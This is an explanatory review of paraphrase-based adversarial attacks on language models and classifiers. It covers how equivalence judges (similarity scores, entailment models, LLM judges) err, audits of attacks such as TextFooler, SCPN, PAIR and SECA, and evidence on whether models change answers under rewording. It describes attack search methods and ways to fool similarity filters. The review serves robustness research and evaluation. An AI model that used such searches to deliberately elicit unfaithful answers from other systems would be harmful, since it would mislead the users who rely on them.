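Every attack needs a way to decide whether a rewording means the same as the original, and every available method makes mistakes. When people have checked automatically generated adversaries, they have rejected between about 25% and about 70% of them. Some reported failures are therefore cases where the rewording changed the meaning and the model correctly changed its answer.

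### Small changes that alter the meaning

Turning an active sentence into a passive one usually preserves its meaning, but can change it when the sentence contains words like "every" and "one". "Every critic praised one film" can be true if each critic praised a different film, but most readers would take "One film was praised by every critic" to be about a single film.

Moving a phrase can change what it applies to. In "The minister said that taxes had risen on Monday", Monday is probably when taxes rose, but in "On Monday, the minister said that taxes had risen", it is when the minister spoke. Order also affects emphasis. "The film is slow but moving" and "The film is moving but slow" state the same two facts, so each entails the other. But the first sounds like a recommendation and the second like a complaint, so a sentiment classifier may be right to give them different labels.

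Dropping "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all the words in place. Conversely, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as paraphrases that share no words. The two are not strictly equivalent, since "stop" implies that the listener is already postponing something.

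Other pairs are equivalent only in context. Wahle notes that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" convey roughly the same thing when it is clear which dog the speaker means. But replacing "chihuahua" with "dog" can change the meaning of other sentences, since someone who dislikes chihuahuas may well like other dogs.

A change from statement to question, as in SCPN's burglar example, is easy to see but hard to assess with any test based on entailment, because questions are neither true nor false.

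Changes in meaning are harder to spot when a paraphrase reads like a riddle. Zinkovich and colleagues found that PAIR, one of the attacks they compared with SPARTA, sometimes replaced a plain phrase with a long description. It turned "the sauce" into a somewhat fluid component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish, a description that fits oil or dressing equally well. "The youngest person" became the person who would stand nearest the beginning if everyone lined up in order of birth. The researchers object that this is wordy and indirect, but it also seems to be wrong, since the person born first is the oldest. Language-model judges rated both descriptions as valid paraphrases.

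### Similarity scores

The check that takes the least compute converts both texts into vectors and accepts the pair if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example of how badly this can fail. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a network widely used for this purpose, gives "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down" a similarity of 0.93. Earlier attacks used thresholds of 0.8 or 0.5 with the same encoder, so they would have accepted the pair. The premise described two bearded men sitting side by side, so the entailment classifier under attack was right to change its answer to contradiction, but a standard attack would have counted the change as an error.

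Similarity scores are best at rejecting non-paraphrases that use different words from the original sentence. Morris measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random paraphrase scores higher than a random non-paraphrase (guessing gives 0.5). The Universal Sentence Encoder reached 0.83 on pairs of Quora questions but 0.61 on PAWS, a dataset that includes non-paraphrases made by scrambling the words of a sentence. SCPN's errors are probably more like the non-paraphrases in PAWS, because SCPN also rearranges sentences.

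Choosing a similarity threshold is also difficult. A score of 0.8 from one encoder may correspond to 0.5 from another. And because changing one word barely affects the score of a long text, a threshold that suits short texts may be too lenient for long ones.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model tests equivalence more directly, since two sentences are usually defined as equivalent when each entails the other. The judge runs the model in both directions and accepts the pair only if both scores are high. Similarity scores often miss a dropped clause, like the one cut from the soup review, but this test should catch it.

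*BALAR* (2026) relaxes the rule, counting two answers as equivalent if neither contradicts the other and at least one entails the other. This suits marking answers to puzzles where a correct solution may leave out minor details. It would be too lenient as a test for paraphrase adversaries because it would accept that review.

The main weakness of using entailment models as judges is that they are also targets of paraphrase attacks. In 2018, SCPN broke a third of the examples given to one. A judge with the same weakness will sometimes reject good paraphrases and accept bad ones. Entailment models have improved since then, but researchers often choose a small, older one as a judge because it needs little compute.

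Combining tests therefore makes sense. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) requires agreement from two language-model judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and then entailment scores above 0.75 in both directions. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes the rewordings, so neither judge evaluates its own output. A faulty rewording is accepted only if it passes every test, although the tests may miss some of the same errors.

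### Language models as judges

A language-model judge can follow a written definition of equivalence. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the judge decides whether two questions ask and imply the same thing and could replace each other in the same context. Sharma and colleagues tell their judge to imagine being an expert in the subject and to check that technical terms stay equivalent. This check matters in fields such as law and medicine, where an everyday synonym may have a different technical meaning.

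Zinkovich and colleagues tested how well such judges agree with people by labelling 310 pairs of original and adversarial queries by hand and comparing the labels with Qwen3-32B's decisions under several set-ups. With the simplest prompt, the model only had to decide whether the two queries were paraphrases. With a longer prompt that included ten worked examples, it scored each pair on a five-point scale, and only a 5 counted as acceptance. They also tried two filters, one for rejecting changes to capitalisation or final punctuation and one for rejecting pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.825.

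Precision is the share of pairs the judge accepted that people found valid. Recall is the share of valid pairs that the judge accepted, and F1 combines the two. The published rates imply that people found 111 of the 310 pairs valid, which gives the counts below.

| Set-up | Pairs accepted | Of those, valid | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 223 | 107 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
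| Longer prompt | 198 | 105 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Longer prompt and both filters | 140 | 94 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

With the simple prompt, the judge was wrong about more than half of the pairs it accepted. The filters helped more than the longer prompt, but a third of the accepted pairs were still invalid. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reached a precision of 0.80 with the simple prompt and both filters, but it rejected 40% of the valid pairs.

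These figures don't show how Qwen3-32B would do on ordinary paraphrases, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs. They took 210 of the 310 pairs from those the judge had already given the top score, and in 60 of these the adversary was more than twice as long as the original. They also counted a changed capital letter or a missing full stop as invalid, though few people would call either a change of meaning. This rule accounts for an unknown share of the simple prompt's errors. But the best result is probably slightly too high, because they chose the similarity threshold using the same 310 pairs.

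### People do not share one standard

A judge's score depends on the human labels it is compared with, and those labels follow different ideas of what a paraphrase is. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) brought together ten datasets to study this. A specialist in semantics and a student independently decided which of 338 sentence pairs were paraphrases. Earlier raters had scored all of these pairs between 4 and 5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 5. The two agreed on 83% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.63 (where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After discussion, they counted only 109 of the pairs as paraphrases. Both sometimes rejected a pair that the original raters had given a 5, which was supposed to mean full equivalence.

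Older datasets use a much looser definition of paraphrase. In the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which pairs sentences found on the web, non-specialists accepted two thirds of the pairs as paraphrases. Michail and colleagues gave both datasets to a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and changed only the task description.

| The prompt asks whether the sentences are | Errors on MRPC | Errors on the 338 strict pairs |
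|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 23.6% | 56.2% |
| "semantically equivalent" | 45.9% | 37.6% |
| "expressing the same content" | 37.5% | 41.7% |

The prompt that worked best on one dataset worked worst on the other. Asking for "paraphrases" made the model lenient, which matched the lenient labels, while asking for "semantically equivalent" sentences made it strict. A study could choose a judge that scores well on a respected dataset and still apply the wrong standard to its adversaries. None of the prompts did well on the strictly labeled pairs, where a judge that rejected every pair would have been wrong only 32% of the time.

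Training a classifier on a single dataset caused a similar problem. After training on PAWS, the XLM-R model made errors on only 15% of PAWS-style pairs. But it also accepted as paraphrases 47% of a set of pairs that people had rated between 0 and 3 for similarity, so it had learned to handle one type of trick but not to recognize paraphrases in general.

Some of Llama's mistakes were surprisingly basic. Under all three prompts, it rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl". It also accepted a pair in which sleeper cells were not the source of the threat in one sentence and were the only significant threat in the other. The model was a compressed version of a small 2024 model, and larger current models should do much better on such pairs. But a better model would not settle the disagreement about standards, because someone still has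 to decide whether "My dog is sick" is close enough.

Human ratings of adversaries also depend on the question raters are asked. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning.

### Two audits of automatic attacks

Morris and colleagues evaluated two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved, and the researchers set the pass mark at 4, which meant "agree". TextFooler's adversaries averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. One TextFooler adversary changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

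The researchers did not report how many individual adversaries passed. They tightened TextFooler's filters until the average rating was about 4, then ran the attack again. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts, and added a grammar checker. With the new filters, success rates against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

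Nearly all of the drop came from the filters for meaning. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rates by less than two points, while removing the limit on word similarity brought them back to between 53% and 87%. The 5–15% figure does not exactly match the share of examples on which BERT has a real weakness, because such strict thresholds must also reject some good rewordings and an average rating of 4 still allows some bad ones.

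The audit also shows that an attack's success rate can depend as much on how lenient its filters are as on how good its search is. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's because its filters accepted more rewordings. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same filters, GeneticAttack's was slightly more successful, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

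Wang and colleagues audited a larger set of attacks, including SCPN, to build their Adversarial GLUE benchmark. They conclude that around 90% of adversaries either change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but their own breakdown, which covers five word-level attacks, does not support this. Filters removed most adversaries before anyone read them, either because they did not fool two other models or because they changed more than 15% of the words. Annotators read the rest, and at least four out of five had to agree on the original label.

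| Task | Did not fool the other models | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Survived | Survivors among those people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 30% |
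| Are the questions duplicates? | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 32% |

The last column is the most useful for judging meaning. Between 29% and 47% of the adversaries that reached annotators passed, which is low but well above 10%. Some of the failures reflect ordinary disagreement among annotators. Annotators were 89% accurate on unaltered film reviews, so if their errors were independent, about 91% of those reviews would pass the four-out-of-five test. The same calculation gives about 75% for MNLI. Compared with these estimates, the attacks cut the pass rate roughly in half on film reviews and by more than that on MNLI.

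Wang and colleagues don't give this breakdown for SCPN, but they do report how well annotators agreed on the labels of its film-review adversaries before the human filter. The kappa was only 0.29, compared with 0.74 for unaltered reviews, so many of SCPN's sentences were apparently hard to interpret. An ambiguous sentence hasn't necessarily changed in meaning, but it's still unfair to call the classifier's answer an error.

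A few bad examples may have passed even this audit. The paper prints one possible case from the task of finding duplicate questions. The original questions differ because one asks whether someone can learn mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26 and the other asks about learning it at 24. The attack seems to have changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which makes the two near duplicates, so the classifiers were probably right to switch to "equivalent".

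### Correcting the SCPN result

Iyyer and colleagues reported a broken rate of 41.8% for SCPN on film reviews and a validity of 77.1%. Multiplying the two gives a corrected rate:

0.418 × 0.771 ≈ 0.32

So SCPN found a label-preserving adversary for roughly 32% of the reviews. The same calculation gives 14% for back-translation, so SCPN still does better. On the SICK entailment data, the figures are 26% for SCPN and 17% for back-translation.

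The correction is approximate because validity is measured per adversary, while the broken rate is measured per original sentence, and some sentences have several adversaries. If a sentence has two adversaries, each with an independent 77.1% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.229², or about 95%, which would make 32% too low.

The corrected rate could also be too high. Suppose that 80 of every 100 broken sentences have one adversary each, and 60% of those adversaries are valid. The other 20 sentences have five adversaries each, and 90% of those are valid. Validity over all 180 adversaries is then 77%, very close to the reported figure, but only about 68 of the 100 sentences have a valid adversary, which would reduce the corrected rate to 28%. This pattern is plausible because when a classifier handles nine of ten paraphrases correctly, the one it fails on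 may be a faulty paraphrase.

Sampling error and ordinary disagreement about labels add to the uncertainty. A reasonable estimate of the corrected rate is somewhere between the high twenties and high thirties. These figures concern only labels. The share of reviews with an adversary that means exactly the same thing must be lower, and nobody measured it.

### Why a search finds the judge's mistakes

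A judge can be very accurate on ordinary paraphrases and much less accurate on adversaries. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 rewordings, 90% of them valid. The judge accepts 95% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones. The attacked model changes its output on 2% of the valid rewordings, which is an error, and on half of the invalid ones, where a change is often correct.

| | Valid | Not valid | Share valid |
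|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Accepted by the judge | 8,550 | 100 | 99% |
| Accepted, and the output changes | 171 | 50 | 77% |

The judge is right about 99% of the sentences it accepts, yet almost a quarter of the reported adversaries are its mistakes. The cause is the selection bias already seen with SCPN, since a sentence with a new meaning is much more likely to change the output. In general, if the judge accepts v valid and n invalid rewordings, and these change the output at rates c and d, the share of adversaries that are valid is

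vc / (vc + nd)

This share falls as the model improves. If the model's error rate on valid rewordings drops from 2% to 0.2%, only about 17 valid adversaries remain alongside the same 50 mistakes, so three quarters of the adversaries are invalid. An attack on a very robust model may therefore mostly measure the judge's weaknesses, and a judge that was good enough for the classifiers of 2018 may be inadequate for current ones.

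Real figures fit this pattern, although no study makes the comparison cleanly. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reworded the written reasoning of language models without selecting for failures, and GPT-5.1 judged between 92% and 98% of the rewordings equivalent, depending on the subject. People judged a much smaller share equivalent among the rewordings that SECA's judge had accepted. But the two studies used different texts, and a language model may well be more generous than a person in judging equivalence.

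A search that uses feedback makes the problem worse. If changing a number in a question is the easiest way to change the answer, the search will keep trying such changes until the judge accepts one. The fine-tuned paraphraser in Roth and colleagues' study learned several tricks like this during training. Morris calls a sentence that the judge wrongly accepts a second-order adversarial example, because it is adversarial to the judge regardless of how the target model responds.

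To find out how easily this happens, Morris attacked two similarity measures directly, replacing at least three words in a sentence with their opposites while trying to keep the similarity score high. In one example, the attack changed "love" to "hate" in a remark about people who love certain films and made two similar reversals, but the Universal Sentence Encoder still gave a similarity of 0.92. Morris compared this attack with an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers that used the same measures as filters. At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often. Morris concludes that most published adversaries may be real errors by the target model. That is plausible, but the two attacks swapped different kinds of words and had different requirements, so the ratio doesn't show what share of an ordinary attack's results come from errors in the similarity measure.

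The Universal Sentence Encoder was a better filter than BERTScore in all nine comparisons, even though BERTScore had been better at telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases in PAWS and in a test set built to resemble an attack. A measure that does well on a fixed set of pairs may therefore still be unreliable when an attack searches for sentences it scores wrongly.

### What the valid adversaries still show

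One valid counterexample is enough to disprove that a model is invariant across a set of equivalent inputs. Even if people reject 70% of an attack's adversaries, the model still fails on the other 30%. For example, Morris and colleagues' stricter attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The plural may alter the meaning slightly, but no reader would take the new sentence as praise for a film.

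The remaining failures also occur in models that the researchers didn't use to find them. Wang and colleagues selected adversaries that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, then tested other models on the validated set. DeBERTa, one of the best language models of the time, averaged 93% on the original tasks and 61% on the adversarial ones. It scored 57% on the adversaries made by changing syntax, which include SCPN's. At least four out of five annotators had agreed on the labels it got wrong.

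These scores show that the failures are real and shared between models, but not how common they are in ordinary use, because the benchmark contains only sentences that had already caused several models to fail. To measure how often a model fails, researchers would have to reverse the usual order and have people check a random sample of paraphrases before running the model on any of them. The judge's mistakes would then no longer be concentrated among the failures. The drawback is the amount of checking. If a model fails on 2% of valid paraphrases, people have to approve about fifty for every failure they find.

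## Do current language models still change their answers when a question is reworded?

Yes, models often get one ordinary wording of a question right and another wrong, although such rewording usually lowers their accuracy by no more than about six percentage points. When researchers search for the most damaging rewording of questions that GPT-5 family models had answered properly, the models fail on 10–25% of them in two tests and on 42–70% in a third. Faulty paraphrases, strict scoring and randomness account for part of these figures, and researchers have hardly tested the strongest models of late 2026.

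### Ordinary rewordings

*Same Question, Different Answers*, from July 2026, largely avoids the selection bias described above because the researchers validated their paraphrases before running any model on them. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded near copies and kept only those that passed both a language-model judge and an entailment test in both directions. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92–98%, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing.

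The researchers gave the questions to 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. They used deterministic decoding, so the same input should give the same output. GPT-4.1 had these results on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems:

| Dataset | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions whose result varied |
|---|---|---|---|
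| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

The last column means different things for different datasets. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so GPT-4.1's 15% on GSM8K is the share of problems it solved in some wordings but not in others. It therefore solved every wording of at most 85% of the problems. On the factual questions, a model can also decline to answer, and switching between a wrong answer and no answer counts as variation. Qwen 3 1.7B answered only 1.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its result varied on 47% of them, so most of that variation was between a wrong answer and no answer.

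As in Tran's tests, gains and losses can cancel out. Llama 3 8B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA whether the researchers counted its result on the original wording or its most common result across all wordings, but the two results differed on 17% of the questions.

All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K when the problems were reworded, although their accuracy on the original wording ranged from 63% to 95%. Faulty paraphrases would produce such a uniform drop, since even a perfect solver fails a problem that has lost one of its numbers. GPT-4.1's most common result across the wordings was 93.6% accurate, nearly matching its accuracy on the original. This is also consistent with faulty paraphrases, because one bad paraphrase rarely changes the most common result. However, the researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with a stricter panel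 of judges, so faulty paraphrases are probably not the whole explanation.

The researchers also conclude that models often have the answer stored but fail to retrieve it, because many questions that a model gets wrong in the original wording have at least one paraphrase it gets right. Their test of a remedy only weakly supports this. When they had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, six gave more correct answers, but most of those six also gave far more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so paraphrasing mainly made it guess more often.

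In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks five times each, then tested 34 models on the originals and the paraphrases. On average, a model's answer varied across the six wordings for 15–30% of the questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. The models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. A benchmark with one wording per question can therefore still show which models are better, even while it overstates how good they are.

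This evidence is weaker than the evidence from *Same Question, Different Answers* because Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases. The models averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase of each question, which Lunardi and colleagues take as a sign that the wordings are equivalent. But the averages would also match if both sets contained the same share of faulty paraphrases.

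### The worst rewording

The strongest recent worst-case evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues in August 2026. They gave each model a question and a text containing the answer, as in a system that looks up documents before replying. They then kept the text fixed and searched for rewordings of the question that made the model's answer unfaithful to the text. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to check whether each rewording and its original entailed each other and whether each answer was faithful.

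For commercial models, the researchers adapted two of the search methods described earlier, PAIR and SECA. Each cell below shows the attack success rates for PAIR and SECA, in that order.

| Target model | FailSafeQA (financial filings) | ANAH-v2 (general topics) | FaithEval (false texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 20% / 25% | 18% / 22% | 50% / 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% / 25% | 22% / 24% | 42% / 70% |
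| GPT-5-chat | 21% / 16% | 24% / 10% | 46% / 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24% / 16% | 16% / 14% | 35% / 47% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 12% / 51% | 18% / 40% | 42% / 57% |

The highest rate in the table is 70%, for GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, where its share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%. With 100 examples per dataset, sampling error alone makes that rate uncertain by about ten points either way. The rates also depend heavily on the search method. On financial filings, MiniMax M2.1 looks fairly robust under PAIR but very fragile under SECA. A better search might raise any of these rates.

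FaithEval is a strange test of whether rewording makes a model worse, because its texts are deliberately false. One passage describes a facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious, although it spreads when they bite each other. MiniMax M2.1 first repeated the passage's phrase "non-infectious, cell-cycle disease", but after the rewording it answered that the disease was a transmissible cancer. The second answer is true, but it counts as a failure in the study because it contradicts the passage.

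The FaithEval rates show that rewording a question can change a model's answer from false to true or the reverse, but not that the answers got worse. FaithEval is also unusual because the text conflicts with the model's own knowledge, and a small change in the question may be enough to change which one the model follows. The 10–25% on the other two datasets is a better guide to how the GPT-5 models handle an accurate document.

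Some of the rewordings also don't closely preserve the original meaning. The original question about the Tasmanian devils asks for the best description of the disease. The reworded one asks which "specific, modern biological classification" fits an organism that spreads in this way, which is a different question and points away from the passage. PAIR's instructions encouraged such changes by suggesting ambiguity and subtle hints. In another example, a question about the initial suspected cause of an earthquake became one about the leading theory of its cause. The text describes a dispute in which the first suspected cause was later replaced, so the two questions may well have different answers.

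The paper's only printed example for a GPT-5 model is debatable too. When asked to list all the subsidiaries that a banking company mentions in its annual filing, GPT-5-nano named five. When asked "what are its subsidiary companies?", it named three. The two it left out belong to the company's bank and not directly to the company, so the shorter list is a reasonable answer to the second question.

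Other examples are more convincing. When asked what would "most likely happen next", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly reported from a passage that chickens became healthier after farmers removed the local hawks. When asked for the "most probable subsequent event" instead, it replied that it couldn't answer from the passages given, although the question had hardly changed and the passage still contained the answer.

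Two people checked a random sample of 150 examples. They agreed fairly well with the equivalence judge, with kappas of 0.68 and 0.64, and accepted 82% and 89% of the pairs it had called equivalent. They agreed better with the faithfulness judge, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.86, and confirmed 75% and 87% of the hallucinations it had flagged. If the two judges' mistakes were independent and equally common in every test, between 61% and 78% of the reported successes would be genuine. That would reduce GPT-5-mini's 70% to between 43% and 55%. The true figure could be lower, because a search tends to find the sentences a judge gets wrong.

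Earlier work had shown how strongly a worst-case score depends on the number of attempts. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took a set of everyday requests and made ten paraphrases of each, which GPT-4 drafted and people corrected. A GPT-4 model then compared each answer with one from GPT-4, so that a score of 50 meant an equally good answer. For Llama 2 70B, the worst and best scores moved apart as the researchers considered more wordings:

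| Wordings considered | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

The model appears slightly better than GPT-4 when judged by the best of eleven wordings, but very poor when judged by the worst. The same wording was the worst for all three Llama 2 models only 2% of the time, so the poor results can't be explained simply by badly worded questions. For small models, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts both the questions that fail under a single paraphrase and those that fail under at least one of five. More studies should report both counts, because either one alone is easy to misread.

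### Changed answers or strict marking?

A model can also appear sensitive to wording because of how researchers score its answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which vary the instructions and answer format around a question but not the question itself.

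Many multiple-choice tests take the listed option that a model rates most probable as its answer, instead of marking what it writes. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template. When a language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. On mathematics problems, marking by a language model gave similar results to the usual marking program, which already recognises equivalent expressions. This is good evidence that rigid marking caused most of the swings in accuracy.

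It is much weaker evidence that the models' answers were stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, while for the other 27%, changing the template changed whether the model was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the share with no change was only 52%. Hua and colleagues treat 73% as high agreement, but the pattern is much like that in *Same Question, Different Answers*, where the average stayed stable while many individual answers changed.

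The objection applies to some studies more than others. Lunardi and colleagues took the model's most probable first token as its answer, which could penalise a model that began its reply with a word instead of a number. *Same Question, Different Answers* avoids most of the problem by treating 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer and using a written rubric for facts. Sharma and colleagues' faithfulness judge assesses the whole answer, but it is still strict, because an answer that fails any one of its five criteria counts as a hallucination.

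### Rewording or randomness?

Language models often generate text partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question doesn't. Researchers can separate this effect from that of rewording by also repeating the question word for word. If a model gives the same answer to 95% of repeated questions and 88% of reworded ones, rewording accounts for seven percentage points of disagreement and randomness for the other five.

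In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models that act as judges of text. To compare the effect of rewording with that of simple repetition, they gave each judge every item four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. A typical pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did on all four tasks, and on two of them the difference met the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. The largest effect, about three times the next largest, was on rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

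Subtracting the noise can make a judge that answers yes or no at random look perfectly robust. Such a judge agrees with itself half the time and agrees across wordings half the time, so the difference is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about a judge on any task where it agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Wording errors can also easily inflate such results, and the researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one template had reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no".

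Random variation between runs of the same prompt can be as large as the effect of rewording it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) gave five models five wordings of the same judging instructions, with almost no randomness in their output. Agreement across the wordings averaged a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.89 for repeated runs of one wording. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes output more random, agreement between repeated runs of one wording fell to 0.39. A study that used that temperature and didn't repeat the original prompt could report a large effect of wording where there was none.

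Deterministic decoding removes most but not all of this noise, because small differences in the order of the hardware's calculations can change which token has the highest probability. Even at almost zero temperature, Subasic and colleagues' judges gave identical verdicts in only about 90% of cases. *Same Question, Different Answers* relies on deterministic decoding and includes no repeated runs in its main results, so some of GPT-4.1's variation may be noise. That share is probably small for mathematics problems, which have one correct answer, and larger for borderline cases such as whether a reply counts as declining to answer.

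A search for the worst rewording needs a stricter control, because it gives randomness many chances to produce a failure. Researchers would have to run the unchanged question as many times as the search runs reworded ones. The original SECA study came close to this by running each unchanged question 30 times. Sharma and colleagues set decoding to be deterministic and report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how many of their successes would have occurred without rewording.

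The comparison must also treat repeated and reworded questions alike. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked each model 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each, then asked five reworded versions of each question, also 30 times each. They scored the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.93 for repeats of the same question and 0.96 across the reworded versions, so it seems to have been more consistent when the wording changed.

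This odd result arises because the researchers compared individual answers for repeats, but for rewordings they compared the average vectors of all 30 answers to each form. Averaging cancels out most of the randomness. The reworded forms also told the model how to reason, for example by starting from a prior belief and updating it, so they are not strict paraphrases. Similarity scores can also miss a reversed conclusion. The study shows that both models stay on topic and cover similar content each time, but not that rewording never changes their advice.

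*Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrase as a placebo. It suggests that researchers testing whether a particular prompt edit matters should show that the edit changes the output more than an ordinary rewording of about the same size does. This comparison is needed only because ordinary rewordings also change outputs.

### Do larger models and reasoning help?

Larger models are generally more consistent on questions with a known answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the share of GSM8K problems with mixed results fell from 48% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, to 16% for the largest, with 32 billion. Part of this drop follows from the larger models' higher accuracy. A model that averages 98% over six wordings can get at least one wording wrong on at most 12% of the questions, whereas a model that averages 60% could do so on every question.

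Very weak models can also be very consistent. Accuracy and consistency rose together among Lunardi and colleagues' models with more than 15 billion weights, with a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation was −0.51 among the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that weak models keep giving the same wrong answers. The weakest six were almost certainly doing something even simpler, choosing the same option number every time, since their scores are almost identical on all six benchmarks and close to the 25% expected from guessing.

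Model size helps less when there is no single correct answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size did not predict stability within a single family of judges. In Cao and colleagues' test of everyday requests, scores varied slightly more across wordings for the larger Llama 2 and Gemma models than for the smaller ones, although the smaller models scored so low that they had little room to fall. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that score attempts at a task, and found that larger models in a family were often more sensitive to how the task was worded. Sharma and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often attacks on it succeeded.

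Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes models more consistent when a question is reworded. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason at length before answering made them more accurate and more consistent, though many results still varied. In an older study, Lunardi and colleagues had models write five chains of reasoning and take the most common answer, which usually raised accuracy by less than three points and lowered consistency by about seven. Qwen 3 was trained to reason, whereas most of the models in the older study were only prompted to, which may explain the difference. But training can't be the only factor, since *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to rewording and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so.

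### What about the models of late 2026?

The few tests of newer models are small and mostly concern questions without a correct answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) examined what language models choose to protect in an emergency. In one scenario, a dog and a watercolour are both out in the rain, and the one the model moves second stays there for another minute. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword 285 such prompts, kept the 262 rewordings that two judges accepted, and gave them to four models. They found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the dog first, or its counterpart in another scenario.

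This is the best evidence so far that newer models can be stable under rewording, but it is limited. Each prompt had only one paraphrase, so it is an average-case result. Individual choices may also have changed in opposite directions, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The researchers say the result applies only to the rewordings they tested.

*AlienBench* (November 2026) reports a less reassuring result for Claude Opus 5.5. In this benchmark, a model imagines a creature on another planet and receives a score for how novel the creature is. Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 on the standard prompt and between 3.80 and 4.50 on four rewordings, but 6.57 on a fifth, which asked for an "organism" instead of a creature. "Organism" also covers plants and microbes, so a stranger answer may be a correct response to a slightly different request. Each average comes from only ten answers, so chance may also have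 contributed to the difference.

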